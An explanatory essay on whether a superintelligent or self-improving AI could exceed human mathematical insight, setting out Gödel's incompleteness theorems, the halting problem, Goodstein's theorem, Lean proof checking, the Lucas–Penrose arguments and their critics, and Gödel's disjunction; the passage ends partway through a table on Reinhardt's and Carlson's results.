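# Can superintelligence exceed human mathematical insight, and can self-improvement get it there?

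## The question and the logic behind it

Mathematical insight is the ability to recognise that a mathematical statement is true, and why, rather than just follow rules that happen to lead to it. Philosophers, logicians and computer scientists have argued for most of a century over whether a machine could have this ability, or at least match its results. Two discoveries of the 1930s made the argument precise. The logician Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that every consistent formal system with enough arithmetic can neither prove nor disprove some statements about whole numbers, and a few years later Alan Turing defined exactly what a machine can compute. The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose later concluded from Gödel's result that the mind is not a computer, a claim that is still very controversial, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose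 Argument about Gödel's Theorem*.

Artificial intelligence adds two ideas to the old dispute. A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human minds in almost every field, including mathematics. Recursive self-improvement is a process in which a system improves itself or builds a better successor, which then does the same. The system might change its code, the way it learns, or the hardware it runs on. This process might close the gap if human mathematicians are ahead of present machines only in skill or speed. It is much less clear that rewriting a program could help if they are ahead because insight is not computation, since the result is another program.

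### Four questions

Writers on the subject often run together four questions that need different kinds of evidence:

- Could a machine in principle prove everything that humans can prove?
- Could a machine in practice prove far more than humans do?
- Would a machine understand what it proves?
- Are some mathematical truths closed to humans and machines alike?

"In principle" means that the human in the comparison is an idealised mathematician, who has unlimited time and memory and makes no mistakes. Mechanism is the thesis that some Turing machine (Turing's model of a computer program, explained below) could output exactly the statements this mathematician could prove. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, considers only this thesis, leaving out actual people and everything a mind does besides producing mathematics, such as creativity and falling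 in love. The idealisation is severe. One principle he grants for the sake of argument is that the idealised mathematician knows every truth of elementary logic, and most of those truths have more symbols than the observable universe has particles.

The practical question does not depend on whether mechanism is true. If mechanism is false, a machine could still prove thousands of theorems that no living mathematician would ever reach, while missing some statement that the idealised mathematician would eventually prove. Every machine that anyone manages to build could also be mediocre even if mechanism is true. Finding a correct proof would not show that a program understands it, because the program might have found it by blind search. Truths that no one could prove would be among the statements logicians call absolutely undecidable, which the idealised mathematician could neither prove nor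 refute by any acceptable means. Gödel's theorems do not by themselves establish that such statements exist.

### Formal systems and Turing machines

A formal system is a fixed set of axioms and rules whose proofs a machine can check step by step. The standard example is Peano arithmetic, a system for the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Its language has a symbol 0 and a symbol S for "the next number after", so that 1 is S(0) and 2 is S(S(0)). Two of its axioms govern addition:

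$$x + 0 = x \qquad\qquad x + S(y) = S(x + y)$$

The proof that 1 + 1 = 2 starts with S(0) + S(0). The second axiom turns this into S(S(0) + 0), and the first turns S(0) + 0 into S(0), which leaves S(S(0)). Someone who doesn't know what a number is could check both steps.

Peano arithmetic also has induction axioms, by which if 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. There is one such axiom for each property that the language can express, so there are infinitely many. This is not a problem, because checking whether a given sentence is one of them is routine. Stronger systems include second-order arithmetic, which can also express statements about properties of numbers in general, and the set theory ZFC, which is more than sufficient for all ordinary mathematics, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*.

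A formal system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. It is sound if it proves only true statements. Every sound system is consistent, but some consistent systems prove false statements.

A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer program with unlimited memory. It has an endless tape of squares, a head that reads and writes one square at a time, and a finite number of internal states. Aaronson (2020), in *The Busy Beaver Frontier*, gives an example with two states, A and B:

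| State | If the square holds 0 | If the square holds 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, move right, go to B | write 1, move left, go to B |
| B | write 1, move left, go to A | halt |

This machine starts in state A on a tape full of 0s, moves back and forth, and halts at its sixth step, leaving four 1s on the tape.

The Church–Turing thesis, named after Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church, is the claim that no mechanical procedure can compute anything that a Turing machine, simple as it is, cannot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* states that whenever there is an effective method for obtaining the values of a function, a Turing machine can compute the function. An effective method is a finite list of exact instructions that a person could carry out without insight or ingenuity. Long multiplication is one, and a Turing machine can do it. Conversely,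 there is an effective method for any function a Turing machine can compute, because the machine's program is itself such a list.

The Church–Turing thesis is not a theorem in the ordinary sense, because "effective method" is an informal notion. The best-known evidence for it is that Gödel, Church and Turing defined computability in quite different ways between 1934 and 1937, and the definitions turned out to be equivalent. The thesis covers only what people can do by following instructions, so it cannot settle the point in dispute, which is whether mathematicians do something else when they find a proof.

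Formal systems and Turing machines are two ways of describing the same thing. Given a formal system, a Turing machine can go through every possible string of symbols, check whether each one is a proof, and print the last line of each proof. It eventually prints every theorem and nothing else. This is why results about formal systems, such as Gödel's, bear on machines.

### The halting problem and the busy beaver function

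Some Turing machines halt and others run forever, and it can be very hard to tell which. For example, Aaronson describes a 27-state machine that tests Goldbach's conjecture, the unproved claim that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes. The machine checks these numbers in turn and halts if it finds a counterexample, so it halts if and only if the conjecture is false.

The halting problem is to find a single program that takes the description of any Turing machine and correctly reports, in finite time, whether that machine halts on a blank tape. No such program exists. One proof uses the busy beaver function, which Tibor Radó defined in 1962. There are finitely many Turing machines with n states. In Aaronson's convention the number is $(4n+1)^{2n}$, which is 6,561 for n = 2. BB(n) is the largest number of steps that any of these machines takes on a blank tape, excluding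 the ones that run forever. The two-state machine in the table above halts after 6 steps, and no two-state machine that halts takes longer, so BB(2) = 6.

No program can compute the busy beaver function, BB(n), for every n. Suppose some Turing machine could. Then for any n, you could build a larger machine that writes n on the tape, computes BB(n), and idles for more than BB(n) steps before halting. The number of states needed to write n grows only as fast as the logarithm of n, and the rest of the machine has a fixed size. So for large n, the larger machine has fewer than n states but runs longer than any halting machine with n states. That is impossible, because BB(n) increases with n.

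No program can compute, for every n, the longest that an n-state machine can run before halting. If a program could solve the halting problem, we could use it to do this by listing the n-state machines, discarding those that never halt, running the rest until they halt and reporting the longest run. So no program can solve the halting problem either.

Uncomputability means that no single algorithm works for every n, but people can still hope to work out BB(n) for a particular n, as Aaronson explained to a reader of his blog in *Busy Beaver Updates*. The online collaboration bbchallenge proved in 2024 that BB(5) = 47,176,870, as recorded on its page *Busy Beaver Frontier*. Knowing BB(27) would in principle settle Goldbach's conjecture, because if the 27-state machine has not halted after that many steps, it never will.

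### Gödel's two theorems

The first incompleteness theorem, in the form J. Barkley Rosser gave it in 1936, states that for any consistent formal system F containing Robinson arithmetic, there is a statement in the language of F that F can neither prove nor refute. Robinson arithmetic is a weak system with seven axioms for 0, "next number", addition and multiplication, and no induction.

The second incompleteness theorem applies to systems with slightly more arithmetic, including a limited amount of induction. If F is consistent and contains this arithmetic, then F cannot prove Cons(F), the arithmetical statement that expresses F's consistency.

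The theorem also depends on how Cons(F) is written. It holds only for definitions of provability that meet certain natural conditions, and F does prove the "consistency statement" based on an artificial definition that Rosser devised. The theorems don't apply to every interesting system. The arithmetic of addition without multiplication is complete, meaning that it proves or refutes every statement in its language, and Alfred Tarski showed the same for elementary Euclidean geometry.

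Gödel's proof starts by giving every formula and every proof in F a code number. "The number x codes a proof of the formula with code y" is then a relation between numbers. Checking a proof is mechanical, so F can verify this relation in each particular case. Write Prov(y) for "some number codes a proof of the formula with code y". Gödel showed how to construct a sentence G, the Gödel sentence of F, for which F proves

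$$G \leftrightarrow \neg \mathrm{Prov}(\ulcorner G \urcorner)$$

where $\ulcorner G \urcorner$ is the code number of G. In other words, G is true exactly when F has no proof of G.

Suppose F did prove G. Some number would code that proof, F could verify that it does, and so F would prove Prov($\ulcorner G \urcorner$). By the equivalence F would then prove the denial of G as well, and F would be inconsistent. So if F is consistent, it has no proof of G. But the absence of a proof is exactly the condition under which G is true. Hence G is true, if F is consistent. (To show that F cannot refute G either, Gödel needed a stronger assumption, roughly that F proves no false claim that a number with some checkable property exists. Rosser got round this by using a different sentence.)

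The argument shows only that G is true if F is consistent, and F can also prove that Cons(F) implies G. The second theorem follows, because if F could prove Cons(F), it could prove G. Anyone who claims to see that G is true, even though F cannot prove it, needs some reason to believe that F is consistent.

A Turing machine can search through all the proofs in F and halt only if it finds a proof of 0 = 1. F is consistent exactly when this machine never halts, so by the second theorem a consistent F cannot prove that the machine never halts. Aaronson deduces that a sound formal system can prove the value of BB(n) for only finitely many n. Suppose the machine has 5,000 states and the system could prove the value of BB(5,000). The system could then simulate the machine for that many steps, prove that it never halts, and so prove its own consistency, which the second theorem rules out.

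The first theorem concerns one system at a time, so it does not show, as people often think, that some truths cannot be proved at all. You can add G to F as a new axiom, and then G has a one-line proof. There are also more natural ways to get a stronger system. Second-order arithmetic proves that Peano arithmetic is consistent, third-order arithmetic proves the same of second-order arithmetic, and Koellner follows Gödel in describing how the pattern continues through stronger and stronger systems of set theory. The pattern never ends, because each new system has its own Gödel sentence.

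### Goodstein's theorem

A Gödel sentence written out in full is an extremely complicated formula that no mathematician would care about for its own sake. Goodstein's theorem is true but cannot be proved in Peano arithmetic, and one can explore it with pencil and paper.

Write a number as a sum of powers of 2, then write the exponents in the same way, and the exponents of the exponents, until no number larger than 2 is left. For example, $266 = 2^{2^{2+1}} + 2^{2+1} + 2$. To get the next term of the sequence, change every 2 into a 3 and subtract 1. Write the result in base 3 in the same fashion, change every 3 into a 4, and subtract 1 again. Carry on like this, raising the base by one each time. The sequence that starts from 3 is short:

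| Base | Term | Written in that base | With ω in place of the base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 2 + 1 | ω + 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | ω |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

From base 4 onwards the term is smaller than the base, so there is nothing left to change and the subtractions take over.

The sequence from 4 goes 4, 26, 41, 60, 83, 109 and keeps climbing. The second term is $26 = 2 \cdot 3^2 + 2 \cdot 3 + 2$. After that, each step takes 1 from the last digit while the base goes up by 1. When the last digit is 0, the next step borrows 1 from the middle digit and resets the last digit to one less than the current base. The base then doubles before the last digit runs out again, so each unit in the middle digit adds a doubling. The final borrowing from the first digit happens at base 402,653,184 and resets the middle digit to 402,653,183, and each of those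 units adds another doubling. *Accessible Independence Results for Peano Arithmetic* (Kirby and Paris, 1982) states that the sequence first reaches zero at step $3 \times 2^{402653211} - 3$, counting the opening 4 as step 0. That number has more than 121 million digits.

Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that every such sequence reaches zero. His proof uses ordinals, which continue counting past the finite numbers. After 0, 1, 2 and so on comes ω, then ω + 1, and much later ω² and $\omega^\omega$. The proof replaces every occurrence of the base in each term with ω, as in the last column of the table. Changing the base leaves the ordinal the same, and subtracting 1 makes it smaller. The terms of the sequence may grow for an extremely long time, but the ordinals decrease at every step, and no sequence of ordinals can decrease forever.

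If Peano arithmetic is consistent, it cannot prove Goodstein's theorem. A strong hint came in 1936, when Gerhard Gentzen used induction along the ordinals up to $\varepsilon_0$ to prove that Peano arithmetic is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, Peano arithmetic therefore cannot justify that form of induction. Goodstein's theorem could still have had a more elementary proof, but in 1982 Kirby and Paris showed that it has none in Peano arithmetic. They attributed this to the immense time the sequences take to reach zero. Second-order arithmetic and ordinary set theory both prove the theorem.

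Peano arithmetic can prove, for any one starting number, that the Goodstein sequence from that number ends. Its axioms are too weak to prove Goodstein's theorem, which says that every such sequence ends. A program that uses the axioms of set theory can derive the theorem as well as any human can, so the example shows a limit of Peano arithmetic rather than of machines.

### How Lean checks a proof

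Lean is a programming language in which a mathematical proof can be written so that a computer checks every step. In Lean each mathematical statement is a type, in roughly the sense in which "whole number" is a type of data in other programming languages, and a proof of the statement is an expression of that type. To check a proof, Lean works out the type of the expression and compares it with the statement. Here is a complete example:

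```
theorem one_plus_one : 1 + 1 = 2 := rfl
```

The term `rfl` is a proof that a thing equals itself. Lean computes both sides, gets the same number, and accepts the line. Changing the 2 to a 3 produces an error.

The expression for a serious theorem can be huge, and people rarely write it by hand. They use tactics, small programs that search for steps and assemble the expression. AI systems can do this too, and they wrote many Lean proofs in 2025 and 2026. Nobody has to trust the tactic or the AI system, because a comparatively small program called the kernel checks the finished expression against Lean's rules and rejects it if a tactic has a bug or an AI system makes a false step. The kernel itself has to be right, but it is small enough for people to examine closely, and programmers have written independent checkers to compare with it.

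Lean is a formal system far stronger than Peano arithmetic, and it can prove Goodstein's theorem. Gödel's theorems still apply to it, so if it is consistent, it has a Gödel sentence that it cannot prove. In everyday use, another limit is that the kernel checks the statement as someone typed it. An author can add new axioms or get a definition slightly wrong, and so produce a valid proof of something other than the intended theorem. A human reader still has to compare the Lean statement with the mathematics it is supposed to express.

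## The view that human insight is not computation

Anyone who is sure that Lean is consistent can work out that its Gödel sentence is true, although Lean cannot prove it. Lucas and Penrose both concluded from facts of this kind that mathematicians do something no program can do. They claimed that every program misses at least one truth that people can recognise, not that people are better than computers at mathematics in general.

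### Lucas's argument

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, aimed to refute the thesis that minds are machines. By a machine he meant something with a definite number of built-in assumptions and a definite number of types of operation. It can make random choices, as long as it chooses only between valid steps. The argument goes like this:

1. Someone proposes a particular machine as a complete model of the mind. People can do arithmetic, so the machine must be able to produce truths of arithmetic.
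2. We can write down the machine's assumptions as axioms and its operations as rules. The statements it can produce as true are then the theorems of a formal system.
3. If the system is consistent, it has a Gödel sentence, and the machine cannot produce this sentence as true.
4. A person who follows Gödel's proof can see that the sentence is true.
5. The mind can therefore do something that the machine cannot, so the machine is not a complete model of the mind.
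6. The same reasoning works against any other machine that anyone proposes, so the mind is not a machine.

Adding the missing sentence to the machine produces a different machine with a different Gödel sentence, so Lucas can repeat the argument. Even a machine that keeps adding Gödel sentences to itself has a Gödel sentence of its own.

Turing had already dismissed this sort of victory in 1950 as a "petty triumph" over one machine, which leaves other machines undefeated. Lucas replied that he didn't need to defeat them all at once. He compared the dispute to a game in which the mechanist, who thinks that the mind is a machine, first names a machine, and Lucas then looks for something it can't do. The mechanist can name a new machine as often as he likes, but he wins only if he names one that Lucas can't fault, because he claims that some particular machine matches the mind. This is a good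 answer to Turing if step 4 is right for every machine the mechanist could name, and most of the later dispute has been about that step.

### Penrose's first argument

Lucas could have argued equally well from Turing's result about halting instead of Gödel's theorem. As Lucas (2003) conceded in *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, Turing's result is easier to prove and applies directly to Turing machines. Penrose argued from Gödel's theorem in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), then used Turing's result in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), where he gave the argument in terms of computations that never halt.

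We can list all the computations that take one whole number as input and write $C_q(n)$ for computation number q running on the input n. For example, one of them searches for a whole number that is not the sum of n squares, counting 0 as a square. It halts at 7 when n is 3, but it runs forever when n is 4, because every whole number is the sum of four squares, as Joseph-Louis Lagrange proved in 1770. A mathematician who knows Lagrange's theorem doesn't have to run the search to know that it will never halt on input 4.

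Now suppose that a program A contains every method mathematicians have for recognising computations that never halt. Given q and n, A works on the question of whether $C_q(n)$ runs forever, and halts only when it has established that it does. Suppose also that A is sound, so it never halts by mistake. Penrose's theorem, which Feferman (1995), in *Penrose's Gödelian Argument*, traces back to Turing's work of 1937, is that A must miss at least one computation that runs forever. The proof takes four steps:

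1. Give A the same number twice. A(n, n) is a computation with one input, n, so it appears somewhere on the list. Call its position k. Then $C_k(n)$ and A(n, n) are the same computation for every n.
2. Let n be k itself. Then $C_k(k)$ and A(k, k) are the same computation.
3. Suppose that A(k, k) halts. A is sound, so $C_k(k)$ never halts. But this is the computation that we have just supposed to halt, which is a contradiction.
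4. So A(k, k) never halts, and neither does $C_k(k)$.

Step 2 is the diagonal step. It turns A's question about other computations into a question about A.

We know that $C_k(k)$ never halts. A has not established this, because A would have halted if it had. So if mathematicians know that A is sound, they know something that A cannot establish, and A does not contain all their methods. Penrose concluded that mathematicians do not use a "knowably sound algorithm" to find out what is true (quoted by McDermott (1995), in *[STAR] Penrose is Wrong*). Penrose then argued that the brain must rely on physics that no computer can simulate and no physicist has yet discovered, and he linked this to consciousness.

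### What would follow for superintelligence

If the argument works, a superintelligent program, like any other, would fail to recognize some computation that never halts. Faster hardware makes A halt sooner, but on the same inputs. A better program might establish that $C_k(k)$ never halts, but because it has its own position on the list, it would miss a different computation.

Recursive self-improvement would not help either. A single Turing machine could run the first version of a program, carry out each rewrite and run the result, so the whole process is one computation. A real system would also learn from the outside world. Penrose (1996), in a reply to commentators on *Shadows of the Mind*, considered robots that do this, and allowed them neural networks, random inputs, simulated environments and even natural selection. The final robot might be almost unimaginably complicated, but he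 held that its builders would know the procedures that produced it, and that those procedures are computational.

The gap might not matter much in practice. Lucas expected machines to outdo people in nearly all respects, and he admitted that the question a machine can't answer is a niggling, even trivial one. A superintelligence with only that defect could still far surpass human mathematicians. Penrose thought the defect was more serious, because a computer has no genuine understanding and sensitive enough questioning would eventually reveal this. One unprovable statement is weak evidence that computers lack understanding. McDermott compared Penrose's reasoning to arguing that toasters are useless by imagining a talking toaster and proving that it must burn at least one slice.

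Lucas also accepted that people might one day build something so complicated that it answered Gödel questions correctly. He would then say that they had created a mind and that it was no longer a machine, even if it looked like one. His argument therefore rules out an artificial superintelligence with human insight only if that superintelligence is a Turing machine.

### The consistency objection

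To get ahead of the machine at step 4, a person has to know that the machine's system is consistent, which the machine cannot prove. The logician Hartley Rogers made this objection in 1957, and Lucas discusses it in his original article.

Feferman pointed out that the person needs to know only that the system is consistent, not that everything it proves is true. A Gödel sentence has the form "every number has property R", where a calculation can check whether a given number has R. The mathematician David Hilbert observed that a consistent system proves no false statements of this form. If it proved one, some number would lack R, and the system could prove that by doing the calculation, which would make it inconsistent. This weaker requirement helps Lucas and Penrose. Most mathematicians are confident that Peano arithmetic is consistent, so they have good reason to accept its Gödel sentence.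 It is harder to be confident that a system as complicated as a human mathematician is consistent.

In *Shadows of the mind, by Roger Penrose*, the philosopher Hilary Putnam (1995) imagined a program as long as the New York telephone book that produces all the rules a mathematician relies on, or could be rationally persuaded to rely on, and no others. He accepted that no program we can know to be sound could simulate all our mathematical ability, if "know" means having no chance of being wrong. But we might know that each rule is sound when we see it, without understanding the program well enough to know that it will never produce an unsound one. Penrose had considered programs simple enough to understand fully and programs too long to write down. Putnam's program is short enough to write down but too complicated to understand. As Putnam read it, Penrose's letter to the *New York Times* replied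 that his discussion of programs too long to write down covers Putnam's program, which can't be right, since people could write it down.

The philosopher Paul Benacerraf had made the related point in 1967 that we might not understand our own system well enough to construct its Gödel sentence. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lucas answered that other mathematicians and computers could help him. They could, because constructing the sentence from a program's code is routine, but their help would not tell him whether the sentence was true.

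Putnam suggested to Lucas in conversation that people are inconsistent machines. Lucas answered that our contradictions are mistakes, which we withdraw when we notice them, and that we don't assert just anything, whereas an inconsistent formal system proves every statement. He added that Gödel's second theorem rules out only a proof of a system's consistency within that system, so we can still argue informally for our own consistency, and that we have to assume it to think at all.

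These are decent reasons to believe that human mathematical methods are consistent, but they are not enough for step 4, which concerns an arithmetical statement about one particular program. Putnam accused Lucas of confusing the two claims. You could be certain that your methods are consistent and not know whether the telephone-book program is, because you don't know that it produces your methods.

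McDermott, a computer scientist, thought that even knowing this wouldn't help. Penrose had claimed that a mathematician who believes a certain system underlies his reasoning must also believe that the system is sound. McDermott said that if someone showed him a program and told him it was a complete description of him, he would expect some of its conclusions to be wrong. The rules that take a computer from one state to the next can be exact while the sentences it prints are false. His example was a program that answers any statement P with "P and not P". A brain could likewise follow exact physical rules and still make mistakes in mathematics.

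Feferman, a logician, found computational models of the mind extremely implausible but still thought that Penrose's argument did nothing to support this view. Criticism of the argument therefore can't all be put down to a prior commitment to AI. Feferman also found a string of technical errors in Penrose's account of Gödel's theorems, but didn't think these undermined the conclusion by themselves.

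### Penrose's reply

Penrose noted that none of the nine commentators had disputed his conclusion that mathematicians use no knowably sound algorithm. He agreed that someone could accept this without contradiction and still think the mind is a computer. We might follow an algorithm that we cannot know, our mathematics might be unsound, or we might know the algorithm without knowing what role it plays. He asked whether any of these possibilities is plausible.

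On the first possibility, he complained that critics kept asking whether a mathematician could know his own "personal algorithm". He was talking about the methods that mathematicians share, explain to one another and check. Mathematicians believe they are doing what they seem to be doing, and if they are right, their methods ought to be knowable. But those methods could be knowable in Putnam's example too. Mathematicians could inspect every method they have ever taught each other, even if the brain process that leads them to accept a new one is far too complicated to follow.

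Penrose also asked where an unknowable algorithm could have come from. It would have to settle some questions that are beyond ZF (ZFC set theory without the axiom of choice), and our remote ancestors' survival never depended on such questions. He thought it more likely that natural selection had favoured a general ability to understand things, and that this ability is not computational. He seems right about natural selection, but it doesn't follow that the ability is non-computational. Our ancestors had no more use for non-computational insight into set theory than for an algorithm that deals with it. If set theory is a by-product of a general ability, that ability could be computational too. Penrose thought otherwise because understanding seems simple, and a simple algorithm would be knowable, so his theorem would apply to it. But an ability can seem simple to the person who has it and still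 depend on very complicated machinery, as eyesight does.

If people built the algorithm instead, they would know how they built it, but they might still not know whether its conclusions are true. Engineers can know every detail of the procedure that trains a neural network and still be unable to vouch for its answers.

Penrose accepted that mathematicians make mistakes, but said that these are correctable in principle and that his argument concerns the ideal standard by which mathematicians correct them. In *Shadows of the Mind* he imagined robots that put a star on the conclusions they consider unassailable. To remove chance errors, he considered every possible combination of robot and environment together and, on McDermott's reading, let the robots vote. He also argued that only a finite number of starred conclusions mattered. McDermott called the final argument ingenious and accepted that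 any program reliable in this sense must miss some statement of limited length. But he did not accept that people could see that the missing statement is true. As in the consistency objection, they would have to know that the program never let a mistake through, and this program is much larger because it simulates whole communities of mathematicians and much of the world around them.

So Penrose's first argument shows only that no program contains all our mathematical methods if we can know for certain that the program is sound. Penrose called a sound algorithm that we cannot know to be sound "very far-fetched" but not illogical, so the rest of his case is a matter of plausibility. The argument leaves open the possibility that a superintelligent program could match all human insight, though people could never be certain that it was sound. Penrose hoped to rule this out with a second argument,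 which Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, found much more interesting than the first.

### Machines that make mistakes

Turing identified a weakness in this kind of argument long before Lucas wrote. In a lecture to the London Mathematical Society on 20 February 1947, he said that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Alan M. Turing Quotes*). Penrose's proof depends on A being infallible. If A can make mistakes, A(k, k) might halt, meaning A has given a wrong answer, or it might run forever, meaning A has missed a truth. We can't tell which from the proof, so it gives us no knowledge that A lacks.

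Rogers had suggested a machine of this kind, which adopts unproved statements as provisional axioms and drops them if they lead to a contradiction. Lucas answered that the machine must have some definite rule for adopting axioms, and that Gödel's method then applies to the resulting system. Putnam disagreed, because Gödel's theorem does not cover programs that can retract statements they had accepted.

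A very simple program shows why Putnam was right. It starts with a claim, for each computation on Penrose's list and each input, that the computation runs forever. It then runs them all, a few steps at a time, and deletes the claim about any that halts. It eventually deletes every false claim and keeps every true one, including the one about $C_k(k)$ for any sound A. This doesn't violate the theorem, because at no point can the program identify which of its remaining claims are final. Lucas's method needs a formal system whose theorems are the claims that the program never deletes, and no such system exists here.

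Penrose asked how mathematicians could even approach a non-computable ideal of correctness if they were only computers. The program approaches such an ideal by ordinary computation. It has no insight and proves nothing, though, and Penrose could say that mathematicians reach a point where they are entitled to stop doubting. But they are sometimes wrong about when they have reached it. McDermott gives the example of Alfred Kempe, who published a flawed proof in 1879 that four colours are enough for any map. Nobody exposed the flaw in print until 1890.

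Turing (1950) also wanted the term "machine" to cover working machines whose builders cannot satisfactorily describe how they work. Present AI systems fit that description fairly well, and they make mistakes too. Neither Lucas's argument nor Penrose's first argument shows that people have an insight that such systems must lack.

### Accurate and trusted systems

A recent theorem does apply to AI systems, because it includes the missing knowledge as an assumption. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, consider systems that either answer a question or abstain by saying "don't know". They use three definitions:

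- A system is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer. It may abstain as often as it likes.
- A group of people trust a system if they assume that it is accurate. They might rely on a proof or on testing, and they might be mistaken.
- A system has human-level reasoning if, whenever a human has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has some chance of solving it as well.

They prove that a system that is accurate and trusted cannot have human-level reasoning. One of the tasks they use is to decide whether a program is well-behaved, which means that it halts on every input. In the simplest case, the AI system A always gives a response and makes no random choices. Consider this program, which consults A about itself:

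```
procedure G
    if A(G) = "well-behaved" then
        loop forever
    else
        return 0
```

If A answers that G is well-behaved, G loops forever and A is wrong. So if A is accurate, it never gives this answer. G then returns 0 and halts, so it is well-behaved. Anyone who trusts A can follow this reasoning to the correct answer, which A cannot give. A longer proof covers systems that make random choices or sometimes fail to respond. Retraining A to answer correctly about G produces a new system, for which Panigrahy and Sharan can write a new G.

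The same gap appears when the question is only whether a program halts within a fixed number of steps, T. For any T, there is a program that does not halt within T steps, and people who trust A can prove this in a few lines. An accurate A has to run for almost T steps before it can output that answer. If T is large enough, no computer anyone could build could run that long.

Allowing a machine to make mistakes, as Turing suggested, is not always enough to escape these limits. Panigrahy and Sharan replace accuracy with a weaker condition, calibration, which permits some errors. If a calibrated system answers "halts" with some probability, that figure must be within 0.25 of the program's actual probability of halting. For any calibrated system that always responds, where abstaining counts as a response, some program provably halts with probability at least 0.99, yet the system must abstain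 on it. A fallible system avoids this result only if its answers about some programs are further off than calibration allows.

The theorem is sound, but it does not show that people have an ability that machines lack. The short proof about G assumes that A is accurate. A second program with that assumption as an axiom could write the same proof, so the gap is between A and anyone or anything that trusts A. Panigrahy and Sharan say that, unlike Lucas and Penrose, they do not aim to separate human reasoning from every AI system. They also do not argue that human reasoning is strictly superior, and they note that it is error-prone and short of resources. An accurate and trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems.

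People might have a similar blind spot. In 1962 the philosopher C. H. Whiteley answered Lucas with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula" (discussed in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Lucas would be inconsistent if he asserted it, so the sentence is true, and everyone else can say so. Penrose disliked such examples because they resemble "This sentence is false". That complaint doesn't apply to G, which is an ordinary program. But to write a version of G about a human mathematician, you would need a program that gives the same answers as the mathematician, and Lucas and Penrose deny that there is one.

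## Penrose's second argument and Gödel's disjunction

Gödel drew a more cautious conclusion from his theorems than Lucas or Penrose did. In a 1951 lecture he argued that either no Turing machine can match the idealised mathematician, or some mathematical statements are absolutely undecidable, or both. Logicians now call this Gödel's disjunction. It leaves open whether mechanism is true. Penrose tried to settle that question with a second argument, which is harder to fault than his first.

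### How Gödel derived the disjunction

Koellner's *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* reconstructs Gödel's reasoning with three collections of arithmetical statements. T contains the true ones, K contains the ones that the idealised mathematician can prove, and F contains the ones that some formal system proves. (F is also the name of the system.) Mechanism is the claim that K is the same as F for some choice of F. Gödel took it for granted that the idealised mathematician knows basic arithmetic and proves only truths. The derivation then takes five steps:

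1. Suppose that mechanism is true, so that K is the same as F for some formal system F.
2. The mathematician proves only truths, so F is sound, and therefore consistent.
3. By the second incompleteness theorem, F cannot prove Cons(F), the statement that F is consistent. But Cons(F) is true.
4. F cannot prove the denial of Cons(F) either, because the denial is false and F is sound.
5. The mathematician can prove exactly what F can, and so can neither prove nor refute Cons(F). It is absolutely undecidable.

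So either mechanism is false or there are absolutely undecidable statements, and Gödel noted that both could be true. He described the undecidable statements as diophantine problems, which ask about whole-number solutions to polynomial equations. But the derivation doesn't produce an example, because it doesn't identify F.

Gödel also saw that the mathematician could never prove that this F is sound. Such a proof would also establish Cons(F), which cannot be proved in F, so K and F would differ. A mind that matched F would be a machine unable to understand its own workings completely. Gödel remarked that such a mind would mistake this inability for a sign that its powers were boundless.

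Gödel believed the first half of the disjunction and rejected the second. He was convinced that the mind is not a machine and that human reason can reach every mathematical truth, but he did not claim to have proved either. He thought both halves were "very decidedly opposed to materialist philosophy". If no machine can match the mind, he argued, then the mind is more than the brain, which looks like a finite machine made of neurons. If some problems are absolutely undecidable, then he thought mathematics could not be a human invention, because creators know everything about what they create.

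He also expected that someone would one day prove the first half. He told the logician Hao Wang that the obstacle was unsolved paradoxes about concepts that apply to themselves, such as truth and provability. Solving them would yield "a clear proof that mind is not machine".

### Doubts about the idealised mathematician

Gödel called the disjunction a "mathematically established fact". Avron (2020), in *The Problematic Nature of Gödel’s Disjunctions and Lucas-Penrose’s Theses*, disagrees, because he thinks that K, the statements that humans can prove, has no clear definition. Mathematicians have proved that no formal system proves exactly the truths of arithmetic (T), so any definite collection of statements must differ either from T or from the theorems of every formal system. Gödel's disjunction applies this to K, but Avron sees no reason to think that K is a definite collection. Mathematicians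 disagree about which proofs are valid. For example, Euclid accepted only potential infinity, while Gödel also accepted actual infinity.

Avron adds that the same reasoning works for other collections, such as everything provable in at least one sound formal system. That collection contains every arithmetical truth, since any truth can serve as an axiom of a sound system. No single formal system proves exactly the statements in this collection, but we can't conclude anything about minds from that.

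The philosopher Timothy Williamson has a related worry, which Raatikainen describes in a review of the 2016 essay collection *Gödel's Disjunction*. Once we start idealising the mathematician, we have no principled place to stop, and every mathematical truth ends up provable in principle. The first half of the disjunction would then be true only because we had imagined a mathematician who can prove everything.

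These are serious doubts about whether the disjunction describes human beings. Koellner shares some of them, but he sets them aside and lets the opponents of mechanism assume a very powerful idealised mathematician. If their arguments fail even then, they will also fail with a weaker idealisation.

### Knowing that one is a machine

In the 1980s the logician William Reinhardt studied formal systems with a symbol for what the idealised mathematician can prove. One of them, EAT, adds axioms for provability and truth to Peano arithmetic. In EAT the mathematician knows every law of logic, draws every logical consequence, and proves only truths. If the mathematician can prove a statement, they can also prove that they can prove it. EAT's notion of truth applies only to statements that do not themselves use the word "true".

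Reinhardt proved Gödel's disjunction in EAT, so there is at least one reasonable set of assumptions on which it is a theorem. He and Timothy Carlson also found out how much a mechanist can claim without contradicting EAT:

| Claim | Consistent with EAT? | Who proved this |
|---|---|---|
| Some Turing machine matches the mathematician | Yes | Reinhardt |
| The mathematician can prove that some Turing machine is a match | Yes | Carlson |
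| There is a particular Turing machine that the mathematician can prove to be a match | No | Reinhardt |

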